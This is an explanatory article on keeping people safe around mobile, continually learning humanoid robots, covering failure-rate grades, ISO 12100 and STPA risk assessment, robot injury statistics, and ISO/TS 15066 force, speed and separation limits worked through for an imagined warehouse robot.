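# Safeguarding autonomous robots that act unsupervised, keep learning and are stronger and faster than people

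## Why fences, fixed programs and stop buttons are not enough

Methods for keeping people safe around robots developed around the industrial arm, which is bolted to a factory floor and repeats one weld or lift all day. The US workplace-safety regulator OSHA cites an industry estimate of more than two million robots at work worldwide by the end of 2018. The methods are mature for robots that stay in one place, but they are poorly suited to newer robots that move around a building, work unsupervised and keep changing after delivery.

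In safety engineering, a hazard is a possible source of injury, such as a moving arm or a falling body. Risk combines how likely a hazard is to injure someone with how bad the injury would be. A safety function is a part of the machine that is meant to prevent injury and whose failure immediately raises the risk. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) defines it similarly. A light beam that halts an arm when someone steps through it performs a safety function, but the program that steers the arm to its next weld does not, even though a mistake in that program can kill someone.

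In newer robots, the steering program is usually a policy, which turns what the robot senses into movements and is most often a trained neural network. Because people don't write a policy line by line, they can't tell from reading it what the robot will do in a particular place. One important kind is the vision-language-action model, a large trained model that takes camera images and spoken or written instructions and outputs robot movements. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the three kinds of model behind recent humanoids, along with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which mostly handles walking and balance, and world models, which predict what will happen next.

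Most of the examples use one imaginary robot. It stands 1.7 m tall on two legs, weighs 70 kg, and moves 15 kg boxes at night in a warehouse aisle that people also use, such as a cleaner or a driver taking a short cut. The robot learns from its own shifts, and its maker also sends it updates. An update is any single lasting change to a robot's software.

Most of this is close to what companies are selling. Agility Robotics' Digit 5 weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall. It can lift 22.7 kg repeatedly and work more than 20 hours a day, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. Agility intends it to share a floor with people, and the first customers are due in early 2027. The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids into warehouses over four years if trials go well, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of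 up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

### The traditional recipe

The classic way to make a robot safe combines a fence, a program that never changes, a button that cuts the power, and staff who know the machine. Each relies on an assumption that used to be so obviously true that few people stated it.

The fence keeps people away while the robot runs. It may be a physical fence with an interlocked gate, which stops the robot when opened, or a light curtain across an opening. This assumes that the robot stays in place and that nobody needs to be next to it while it works. If both are true, the arm can be as strong and fast as the job requires.

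According to OSHA, a robot with a fixed program moves predictably as long as the workpiece and the surroundings stay the same, though even then a complex program can contain rare movements that surprise people. OSHA recommends checksums, short numbers computed from the safety settings, as a quick way to see whether anyone has altered those settings since the last inspection. It also wants the written risk assessment reviewed after any change to the installation. All of this assumes that the robot in operation is still the same as the one the assessors examined.

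A stop button works only if somebody is near enough to see trouble and press it in time, and if the machine is harmless once the power is off. European Union law relies on the second assumption, since it normally requires a machine to cut the energy to its motors once it has stopped. But a balancing robot falls over without power. It needs a dependable way to reach a minimum-risk condition, meaning a posture or place in which it can remain with acceptably little danger.

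Trained staff manage the remaining risks. They lock out the power before repairs. When they teach the robot a new movement from inside the fence, it moves at no more than 250 mm per second, which OSHA describes as slow enough for a person to avoid hazardous contact. They also hold a three-position switch that lets the robot move only while they keep it in the middle position. These measures depend on everyone within the robot's reach knowing the machine and having time to get out of its way.

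### How rarely a safeguard may fail

This recipe is appealing partly because engineers can quantify its reliability. They grade each safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often the function may fail dangerously, meaning that it can no longer protect anyone. The table below gives the bands for functions in continuous use. Its last column applies them to an invented fleet of 1,000 robots, each with one such function and working 20 hours a day, for a total of 7.3 million working hours a year.

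| Grade | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them | Expected per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | one in a million to one in 100,000 | 100,000 to 1 million hours | 7 to 73 |
| SIL 2 | one in ten million to one in a million | 1 to 10 million hours | 0.7 to 7 |
| SIL 3 | one in 100 million to one in ten million | 10 to 100 million hours | 0.07 to 0.7 |
| SIL 4 | one in a billion to one in 100 million | 100 million to 1 billion hours | 0.007 to 0.07 |

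A dangerous failure injures someone only if they are in the wrong place while the safeguard is not working. But the last column shows why a grade that seems excessive for one machine is modest when there are a thousand of them.

Conventional parts can meet these targets. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens cite a standard Siemens emergency stop in which the button and the safety controller together fail dangerously about six times in a billion hours. The design ends in a pair of heavy switches that cut the power, and component makers publish how many cycles such switches last. When the team put a small humanoid behind a light curtain, they could assess everything up to the moment the stop command left the controller. They had no failure rate for the robot's own part, coming to a balanced standstill, so they could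 not grade it. Nobody has comparable figures for a neural network, let alone one that keeps learning.

### Working with nobody watching

Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, says in TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* that it is not really practical to shut robots in a physical cage when they move along aisles where people work. Without a fence, the robot itself has to keep people safe, which starts with recognising them. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive says a humanoid coming down an aisle must recognise that the thing ahead is a human and not a stone pillar.

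When a robot works unsupervised, nobody is stationed at the stop button. The warehouse at night is worse than either a staffed factory or a sealed one because people are there, but none of them has the job of watching the robot, and probably none has had the training. OSHA lists unauthorised entry as a source of danger because the person who enters may not know the hazards or which safeguards are switched on.

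Human operators rarely need to press the stop button, but they have other safety duties. An operator hears a joint grinding, sees a pallet left in the way and tells a visitor to stand back. After a stop, the operator checks that the area is clear before anything moves again. The humanoid cell that Ding and colleagues built will not resume until a person has acknowledged the stop. If a robot stops at night when no operator is on site, it either waits in the aisle until morning, possibly in front of a fire exit, or restarts relying only on its own sensors. A remote supervisor, who watches over robots from elsewhere, can take over some of these duties, but only those that a camera and a network connection allow.

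### Behaviour that changes after approval

A learned policy makes the second part of the recipe less reliable even if it never changes again. OSHA made predictability conditional on constant surroundings, and a mobile robot's surroundings are never constant. The robot therefore meets conditions that differ from those its policy was trained in, a problem engineers call distribution shift. The effect can be large. The robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids completed 56% of trials of household tasks in 30 homes new to them, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). These trials didn't measure danger, but they show how little an assessor can infer from a list of intended tasks about what the robot will do in the next building.

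Then there is change after delivery, and here people use "learning" for several different things. Nguyen and colleagues offer a compact way to separate them. They describe a working robot by its state,

$$s = (\pi, \Phi, M, W, B),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\Phi$ perception, $M$ memory, $W$ the workflow that breaks a job into steps, and $B$ the software's record of the body, including calibration and worn joints. In a fast loop, lasting milliseconds to seconds, the state stays fixed and the robot turns each observation $x$ into an action, $a = \pi(x)$. In a slow loop, over hours to months, accumulated experience $e$ alters the state itself. In simplified form, $s_{\text{new}} = \mathcal{E}(s_{\text{old}}, e)$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is whatever procedure does the updating.

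Adapting within a task happens entirely in the fast loop. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes on a cup and misses. The robot uses new observations to correct its estimate of where things are and changes its next action, but its model stays the same. Commercial robots do this routinely. It raises no new approval problem because the policy is still the one people tested.

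New entries in a robot's memory or skill library persist, but they can leave the neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. This makes them easy to overlook. If a robot gained a new way of lifting boxes without any change to its weights, a checksum over those weights would be the same before and after. Robots that write their own skill libraries are, so far, mostly research systems.

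On-robot training changes the weights from the robot's own experience. This too remains largely in laboratories, and Nguyen and colleagues write that most humanoid policies are frozen after training. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that Leju's Kuavo humanoids could not grip parts steadily when they arrived at a Chinese wheel-bearing factory. They went through about 15,000 rounds of grasp training there, with repeated adjustments to grip force and models. This is a borderline case because the training happened on site, but it looks more like commissioning than like a robot improving itself.

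In the commercial approach, the maker gathers data from robots at work, trains a new version elsewhere and sends it to the whole fleet. The Korea Times' *CJ Logistics deploys humanoid robots at warehouses in Korea* (2026) reports that the company has two humanoids placing cushioning in boxes at a Korean warehouse and plans to turn data from that work into training material. This approach at least lets people check a new version before robots use it. Gao and colleagues treat validating new weights, releasing them and activating them on a robot as separate steps, and people can refuse at any of them. However, a single missed error reaches every robot in the fleet.

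All of these except adaptation within a task can be online learning, which means changing the policy, or another part of the robot's software, using experience that robots gather at work. As of December 2026, robots that retrain themselves between shifts are still mostly found in laboratories, but the European Union's 2023 text already covers machinery that can learn new actions. It forbids changes to settings or rules, including those the machine generates while learning, if they could create a hazardous situation. One practical reading is that the safety functions should stay fixed, with their own checksum, while the policy changes. It is less clear how well this separation works, because a new movement can make an unchanged safety limit ineffective.

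### Stronger and faster than a person can react

The speed limit of 250 mm per second for teaching a robot shows how much these safeguards depend on human reflexes. Suppose a startled person needs half a second to notice a movement and begin to step back. In that time, an arm at teaching speed moves 12.5 cm, a robot walking at 1.5 m per second moves 75 cm, and a hand swinging at 3 m per second moves 1.5 m. Watching out for the robot would not protect anyone within arm's reach from the swinging hand, and neither would a stop button, even if someone already had a finger on it.

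"Faster" here refers to a single movement. Over a whole job, today's humanoids are often slow. City News Service reports that the Kuavo robots need 35 to 40 seconds to load a part that a skilled worker loads in about 15. Working slowly doesn't make a robot safe, because it can spend most of a minute lining up a grasp and still move its elbow too quickly for the person behind it to avoid. A small payload doesn't make it safe either. OSHA warns that even harmless-looking robots that carry only 3 kg can be used in very dangerous applications, depending on what they hold and where.

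### The three together

Suppose the warehouse robot's training rewards speed. Over a week of nights, it picks up a habit of swinging each box out over the aisle at chest height, which clears a shelf post without slowing down and saves a second per box. Nearly every swing hits nothing, so the training rewards it as a success and the habit gets stronger. When the cleaner comes round the end of the rack, a swinging box could hit them.

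The outcome would probably have been better without any one of the three properties. A fixed program would have contained the swing on the first day, when testers were looking for such faults. A person on shift would have seen it by the second night and complained. A slow, weak arm would only have nudged the cleaner. With all three properties, the error appears after the last inspection, nobody sees it while it is still harmless, and the robot swings at full force before the cleaner can move away. If the maker then trains the next fleet update on that week's data, the swing may turn up in other warehouses too.

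This also suggests the simplest remedies, which are to remove one of these properties. European Union law tells manufacturers to eliminate hazards where they can before adding protective devices, and a warehouse should likewise lock the aisle at night if it can. Freezing the policy between inspections also helps, as does slowing the arm whenever a person might be near. Each remedy takes away something the buyer wanted. People who need to walk through the aisle can't use it when it is locked, a frozen policy stops improving on the job, and present humanoids have no speed to spare.

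## Listing the hazards: risk assessment and the record of injuries

Engineers use a risk assessment to work out which dangers justify giving up a walkway, a faster arm or a robot that improves on the job. For machinery, they usually follow ISO 12100, an international standard that covers machines of every kind. The procedure is mostly a disciplined way of writing things down, and it works well when the people using it know what the machine will do.

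### The procedure, step by step

The designer first sets the machine's limits: what it is for, who will be near it, how much room it needs and how long its parts last. These limits must allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver stepping over a taped line to take a shortcut. For the example robot, the limits might be that it handles boxes of up to 15 kg, works only at night in one aisle with a level floor, and may have untrained adults nearby.

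The designer then lists the hazards in every phase of the machine's life, from unpacking to scrapping. Cleaning, clearing a jam and recovering from a power cut each need their own entries, separate from normal running.

The assessor next estimates the risk from each hazard. The likelihood of an injury depends on how often people are exposed, how often the dangerous event happens, and whether a person could get out of the way. ISO 12100 does not impose a formula, and many companies use scoring tables. Assessors sometimes need an experiment to determine severity. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes tests in which the German Aerospace Center used a lightweight arm with sharp tools, such as a screwdriver or a knife, on lamb tissue and artificial skin. With collision detection switched off, the tools went deep into the tissue. An assessor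 who had considered only the arm's weight would have scored the severity too low.

If a risk is too high, the designer reduces it in a fixed order, first by changing the design, then by adding safeguards such as sensors and guards, and last by providing instructions and warnings. Design changes come first because a lighter arm, for example, makes a collision less harmful even if a sensor fails or a tired person doesn't read a sign. After each measure the designer estimates the risk again, because the measure can create a new hazard. For example, cutting the power to a balancing robot can make it fall.

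Here is how a first pass might look for the warehouse robot.

| Hazard | In the aisle | Design | Safeguard | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking | An elbow or a box hits a passer-by | Lighter arm, lower top speed | Sensors that slow the arm when someone is near | Mark the robot's reach on the floor |
| Crushing | The robot traps someone against a rack | Wider aisle, no gaps at the joints that fit a finger | Force limit that makes the arm back off | Stay out of the space between robot and rack |
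| Falling | 70 kg of robot lands on someone | Wheels or a lower body | Controlled crouch when balance is going | Keep more than the robot's height away |
| Dropped load | A 15 kg box lands on a foot or a head | Lower shelves, a gripper that holds without power | Grip sensor that halts a slipping lift | Never stand below a lift |
| Learned change | The robot starts swinging boxes over the aisle | Fixed limits on where the arm can go | Checks on each update before use | Tell staff what changed and how to report odd movements |

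The last row is an odd one. A learned change injures nobody by itself, but it can alter the estimates in all the other rows. Take the swinging habit, with invented numbers. The robot moves 400 boxes in a ten-hour night, or one every 90 seconds, and each swing puts a box over the aisle for one second. People walk through the robot's reach ten times a night and spend two seconds there each time. A swing and a person coincide if the swing starts within a three-second window, so the chance per walk is about 3 in 90. If sensors stop the arm in 99 of every 100 such cases, the expected number of people hit is

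$$10 \times \frac{3}{90} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{300} \text{ per night.}$$

That is about one person a year for one robot, and about three people a night for 1,000 robots with the same habit. Before the robot picked up the habit, no box crossed the aisle, so the same calculation gave zero. The people, the aisle and the sensors have not changed since the assessment.

### Where the list runs out

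Risk assessment under ISO 12100 begins by defining a machine's limits of use, but a robot that accepts spoken instructions has almost none. A night manager might tell a robot running a vision-language-action model to "tidy up that end", where there could be a ladder, a box cutter and an open drum of cleaning fluid. With 50 kinds of object, 20 places to put them and 10 ways of handling them, an assessor has 10,000 combinations to consider, before accounting for people.

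One option is to narrow the limits again, to boxes in this aisle, and enforce them with software that the policy cannot change. This is sound, but the buyer loses most of the generality they paid for. Alternatively, the assessor can stop listing tasks and assess the worst the body could do at its highest speed, full reach and greatest force, with the most dangerous object it could plausibly pick up. This assessment will be pessimistic, but it will stay valid for longer because training can change how a robot uses its motors but can't make them stronger.

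The Texas Department of Insurance advises employers to assess risk both before and after they install or update any robotic system. That is reasonable for an arm that gets new software once a year, but a robot that updates itself every night would need a new assessment every day, and a careful assessment takes a team much longer than a day. The maker therefore has to release changes in batches or assess in advance a range of changes that the robot may make.

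### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which analysts start from control and look at who or what gives commands, and on what information. An assessor working through a parts list tends instead to ask which part could hurt someone and which could fail.

The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the situations that lead to them, such as a person within reach of a moving arm. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of every controller with the commands it sends and the feedback it gets. For each command they consider four ways it could be unsafe:

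- the controller doesn't give it when someone needs it
- the controller gives it when it is dangerous
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it ends too soon or goes on too long

Finally, they work out how each of these could happen, including cases where every part works as intended but a controller's model of the world is wrong.

For the warehouse robot, the diagram would include the policy, the software that assigns the robot to aisles, the remote supervisor, and the people at the maker who release updates. It should also include the training process, which is easy to leave out because it isn't part of the robot. Training changes the policy based on seconds per box and boxes dropped, but this feedback doesn't register when a swing passes 20 cm from a cleaner's head. An analyst could spot that gap in the diagram before the robot started work, without having to guess that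 it would lead to a swing at chest height.

STPA has weaknesses too. It doesn't estimate probabilities, so it doesn't help a company with 200 unsafe scenarios decide which to fix first. The results also depend on the analysts, who can leave a controller off the diagram as easily as an assessor can leave a hazard off a list. And nobody can reliably read a neural network's model of the world from its weights, so analysts can only roughly work out how the policy might go wrong. It makes sense to use STPA to find scenarios and ISO 12100 to rank them and reduce their risk.

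### What has injured people so far

Unsupervised operation was already a problem in 1979, when a robot arm that retrieved parts at a Ford plant in Michigan killed Robert Williams, the first person in the United States known to have been killed by a robot. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) recounts that the arm kept working and that nobody found his body for another 30 minutes.

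Official knowledge of such deaths was patchy. Six years later the US public-health agency, in CDC (1985), described another death as the first documented American case. A worker had entered a robot's work area, and the back of the machine swung round and pinned the worker against a fixed pole. Investigators thought the barrier had probably been better at preventing accidental entry than deliberate entry, and found that none of the staff seemed to have recognised the pole as a hazard. An assessor can check for such poles once if the robot is bolted to the floor, but a walking robot could pin someone against any rack upright it passes.

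Layne, who works at NIOSH, the CDC's institute for workplace safety, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match by hand. The search found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact with the person. The descriptions of 24 deaths (59%) mention maintenance. Seventeen of those specify the kind of maintenance, and in 12 of these the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Layne gives no separate count of people entering a robot's space; the closest figure is the roughly ten descriptions that mention a cell, cage or curtain. All these figures are minimums, because many of the descriptions are short.

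One of the deaths that NIOSH and its state partners investigated resembles the warehouse example. A worker was trying to remove debris from a laser-guided forklift when the vehicle started again and crushed the worker. Layne's account mentions no broken part. An analyst using STPA would record this as a command to resume given while a person was within reach, and would ask how the forklift's controller interpreted the removal of the debris.

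According to EHS Daily Advisor, industrial robots work inside enclosures, so people mostly meet them while installing, adjusting or repairing them. Injury records therefore include few people other than technicians, but this doesn't mean that humanoids will mainly endanger technicians. Without an enclosure, cleaners are exposed too, and technicians are no safer than before.

Two other American studies cover injuries that people mostly survived. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) examines the reports that employers must send to OSHA after a severe injury, such as an amputation. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest and largest count. Three reviewers read 2,399 possible claims and accepted 1,076 as robot-related.

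| Study | Cases | Fixed robots | Mobile robots | Mobile share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 34 | 7 | 17% |
| Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2015–2022 | 77 severe accidents | 54 | 23 | 30% |
| Suresh and colleagues, 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 937 | 64 (75 unclear) | 6% |

The mobile share is largest in the study with the most recent cases, as one would expect with more robots moving about, but the three studies differ in too many ways to establish a trend. Sanders, Şener and Chen found that fixed robots mostly took off fingers and broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet, probably because the mobile robots of those years were low carts and forklifts. A humanoid has feet at floor level and hands at head height, so it could plausibly cause both kinds of injury.

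None of the three studies has a category for robots whose behaviour came from training, or for robots that kept learning at work. Layne writes that most of the deaths appeared to involve traditional industrial robots. Nobody recorded how many involved a learning robot, though the number may well be zero.

The Ohio claims include some injuries that a list of moving parts would miss. In 202 cases, almost a fifth, the robot had no power. Overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot equipment, accounts for 21% of claims. Humanoids add to this hazard, because somebody has to lift an awkward 70 kg machine off the floor after it falls. Falls, slips and trips by people make up 11% of claims but 30% of the cost. Cleaners and janitors filed 22 of the claims. Transport, warehousing and utilities together produced only four, but this is weak evidence of how safe warehouse robots are, since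 the data stop in 2020 and leave out most very large employers.

Suresh and colleagues also classify 76% of the claims as involving collaborative robot work, in which people and robots share a space. That figure is questionable because they report that safety standards for collaborative arms arrived in 2012 and 2016, while the claims go back to 2001 and were more numerous in the early years. Their category includes welding and material handling, so it probably covers many ordinary arms with a worker standing nearby. For more than half of the claims, the reviewers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage.

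These counts all depend on how their compilers defined a robot. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* gives an earlier NIOSH figure of 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, about 50% more than Layne found over a longer period. One cause of the confusion, according to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types*, is that injury records have had no standard codes for robots. For South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing.

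### Humanoids

The evidence on humanoids is limited to scattered incidents and accusations, and is much weaker than the studies above. In June 2026, news aggregators carried a report that a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid about half as heavy as the example robot, had kicked a child in Xinjiang. It is unclear whether a person was steering it by remote control. If so, the incident is evidence about what an operator can see and how quickly they can react; if not, it is evidence about the robot's policy and the safeguards that should have kept a child out of range. Until that is known, an assessor can conclude only that children belong on the list of people who may be nearby.

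The lawsuit against Figure, the American humanoid maker, contains more detail, nearly all of it from one side. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed the complaint in California federal court on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

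Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports Gruendel's claim that Figure had no formal safety procedures, incident-reporting system or risk assessment process when he joined. He says that in a July 2025 impact test, a robot produced twenty times the force at which people feel pain and, by his calculation, more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. He also says a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door.

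Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims are falsehoods, which it will discredit in court. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel is seeking damages and a jury trial. News coverage since then does not appear to have recorded a ruling or settlement, so his claims remain allegations.

The force figures are difficult to use without knowing how Gruendel measured them and for which part of the body. If the refrigerator incident happened as he describes, it was a near miss and would not appear in a count of deaths, severe injuries or compensation claims. Yet an assessor would most want to hear about this kind of event, because it shows a hazard before anyone is hurt.

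### Why there is no injury rate

An injury rate is the number of injuries divided by exposure, such as the hours people spend near working robots. Both numbers are missing for humanoids. Makers announce sales and pilots but do not publish the hours their robots spend around people, whereas some driverless-car companies publish the miles their cars cover. Rates are hard to obtain even for ordinary robots. The yearly number of Ohio claims fell by about half over the 20 years, but Suresh and colleagues could not tell whether the work had become safer per worker, because they lacked reliable employee counts.

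A record without injuries is weak evidence that robots are safe unless it covers many hours of work. If injuries happen at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives $\lambda T \approx 3$, so after $T$ hours without an injury, a company can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below $3/T$. Showing that the rate is below one injury per million hours therefore takes three million hours without an injury. A fleet of 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day would reach that total in 150 days. A pilot with two robots, the number that CJ Logistics has in Korea, would need about 205 years working the same hours.

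This assumes that the robots stay the same. If the maker changes the policy every week, the large fleet collects only 140,000 hours on each version, and a week without injuries rules out only rates above about three injuries a week. Hours on earlier versions still provide some evidence if the change is small, but somebody has to show that it is small.

Recording near misses would help, since they are more common than injuries and would reveal a bad change sooner. Suresh and colleagues suggest including the robot's model number in injury reports. For a robot that learns, reports of injuries and near misses would also need the exact software version and whatever the robot had added to its memory, because the robot may behave differently by the time an investigator arrives.

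## Limiting force, speed and distance

A company can cap how hard a learning robot hits people and how close it comes to them while moving, even if it can't list everything the robot might do. Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people but keeps it slow and weak enough that the contact does no harm. Speed and separation monitoring slows the robot as a person approaches and stops it before they touch. Neither method requires the company to know what the robot's policy has learned, provided the policy can't change the limits.

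The separation formula and the contact limits both come from ISO's technical specification ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016). Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, trace its contents into ISO 10218-2:2025, the current standard for installing industrial robots. IBF Solutions reports that this has been a harmonised standard in the European Union since September 2026. The separation formula is now in a binding annex. The contact limits are in Annex M, which is officially informative, but the main text relies on it and requires installers to measure contact forces and pressures. The limits did not change in the move, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*.

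According to Hartmann and colleagues, ISO 10218-1:2025, the companion standard for robot makers, excludes applications with mobile platforms. Anyone who applies these numbers to a walking robot is therefore using them outside their intended scope.

### Where the contact limits come from

The limits cover pressure and force at 29 points on the body, and the two kinds were derived differently. The pressure limits come from a study in which researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a small probe against 100 healthy adults until the feeling of pressure turned into pain. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers who commissioned the study, explains that each pressure limit corresponds to the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain by the time the pressure reached the limit.

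The insurers' research institute drew the force limits from 180 publications, not from those volunteers, aiming to prevent even minor injury. People tolerate a short blow better than a steady squeeze, so the specification doubles both kinds of limit for brief contact, except on the skull, forehead and face.

DGUV considers the force limits conservative enough. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) call them preliminary in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, and tested 112 people in order to replace them. To test pinching, they used a hand-cranked device that pushed a probe into the body at 1 mm per second until the subject released it. To test blows, they used a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kg that struck repeatedly, slightly faster each time, until the subject reported pain. The subjects wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that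 they could not tense their muscles beforehand. They therefore reasonably represent people who don't see the robot coming, such as a cleaner.

Pain thresholds differed between men and women in some parts of the body, so a single figure per body part can't fit everyone. The team's doctors ruled out testing the neck muscle because a blow there might damage vital nerves. Work on a successor to the 2016 limits began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN.

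### How fast a robot may hit someone

A force limit is awkward to build into a robot, because the force exists only once the robot has hit somebody. Engineers convert it into a speed limit. They treat the moving robot part as one mass, $m_R$, the person's body part as another, $m_H$, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness $k$. The force peaks when the spring is shortest, and at that moment the two masses are moving at the same speed. Conservation of momentum then gives the energy that has gone into the spring as $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2$, where $v$ is the speed of impact and $\mu$ combines the two masses. A spring under force $F$ holds $F^2/2k$. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

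$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R + m_H}.$$

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for the chest: a force limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. For a brief blow, the force limit doubles to 280 N. If the warehouse robot's arm acts like a 4 kg mass at the hand, the reduced mass $\mu$ is 3.6 kg and the arm may move at up to 0.93 m/s. When the arm holds the 15 kg box, it acts like a 19 kg mass and the limit drops to 0.49 m/s. If the robot walks into someone while carrying the box, the moving mass is 85 kg and the limit is 0.34 m/s, less than a quarter of an ordinary walking pace.

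The same calculation for other kinds of contact gives these speeds, in metres per second:

| Contact | Arm alone (4 kg) | Arm with box (19 kg) | Robot with box (85 kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move away | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Chest, trapped against a rack | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Hand, free to move away | 1.42 | 1.34 | 1.32 |
| Hand, trapped | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Face, free to move away | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

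The rows for trapped body parts use the force limit without doubling it and treat the body part as immovable, as Zanella and colleagues recommend. They argue that the specification can underestimate the danger of trapping because it lowers the permitted force, but its calculation is still based on a person who can recoil.

Treating the whole robot as one 85 kg mass is cautious. The specification's simplified formula counts half of the robot's moving mass plus the load, which gives 50 kg and a speed limit of 0.38 m/s. This formula suits an arm on a fixed base, where the parts near the base hardly move, better than a robot whose whole body is travelling. Zanella and colleagues report that even for a fixed arm, the formula is usually too strict but is too lenient in some postures.

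A robot that stops when it detects contact still needs the speed limit. In the spring model, a 4 kg arm reaches its peak force on a chest about 19 milliseconds after first touch. Robots that wait to feel a collision react too slowly to reduce that first peak much, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). A quick reaction still helps because the arm can back off before it squeezes the person.

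The $v$ in the formula is the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other. If a driver walks into the robot at 1.6 m/s, the impact is far above the limit even if the robot is stationary. The robot is no more to blame for this than a pillar would be, but it can't satisfy the limits just by being slow, which is one reason to keep some distance as well.

### How far away a robot must stay

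The robot has to begin stopping early enough that the person can't reach it while it is still moving. The required separation is

$$S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

Here $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other. $T_r$ is the time the system needs to react, $T_s$ is the time the robot needs to stop, and $S_s$ is the distance it covers while stopping. $C$ allows for how far a hand or arm can intrude before the sensor detects it, and the two $Z$ terms cover errors in locating the person and the robot.

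If a robot approaching a person at 1.5 m/s reacts in 0.1 s and then brakes evenly to a halt in another 0.5 s, it travels 0.15 m before it reacts and about 0.38 m while braking. In the same 0.6 s, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, the speed Ding and colleagues used in their humanoid cell, covers 0.96 m. The two therefore need to start about 1.5 m apart, before any allowance for reach or sensor error. Nearly two-thirds of that distance is the person's own movement, so slowing the robot to 0.34 m/s, with the same stopping time, only reduces it to 1.1 m.

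Small tabletop robot arms need much less separation from people. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a person moving at 0.8 m/s and an arm that moves at 0.3 m/s and stops in 0.15 s. Those values give a separation distance of roughly 0.35 m, including all allowances.

A laser scanner often monitors two nested zones. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which the robot runs at full speed while the outer zone is empty, slows proportionally as a person crosses it, and stops when they enter the inner zone. Newer software recalculates the distance continuously.

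Stopping for people takes little time at night. If ten people pass and each stop takes 20 seconds, the warehouse robot loses just over three minutes of a ten-hour shift. On a busy day shift, the same rule could leave it standing still for much of the time, since anyone squeezing past in a narrow aisle has to come closer than 1.5 m. Power and force limiting suits the busy shift better because it lets people come close. But used alone, it has to allow for contact at all times, so the robot moves at only 0.34 m/s even in an empty building and takes more than four times as long to cover the aisle.

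The sensible arrangement is to use both, as some researchers already do with robot arms. The robot moves at full speed when nobody is near, slows to a speed at which contact would be safe when somebody might be near, and stops when a person gets close.

The stopping time is the least reliable number in the separation formula. Ding and colleagues found that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing policy and on where it is in its stride, and they used the worst value they measured. This matters for a robot that learns, because its stopping time can change. Suppose an update gives it a more efficient walk that takes 1 s to stop instead of 0.5 s. The required distance rises from 1.5 m to about 2.7 m, but the scanner's zones stay as the installer left them, and the problem goes unnoticed until a person gets in the way.

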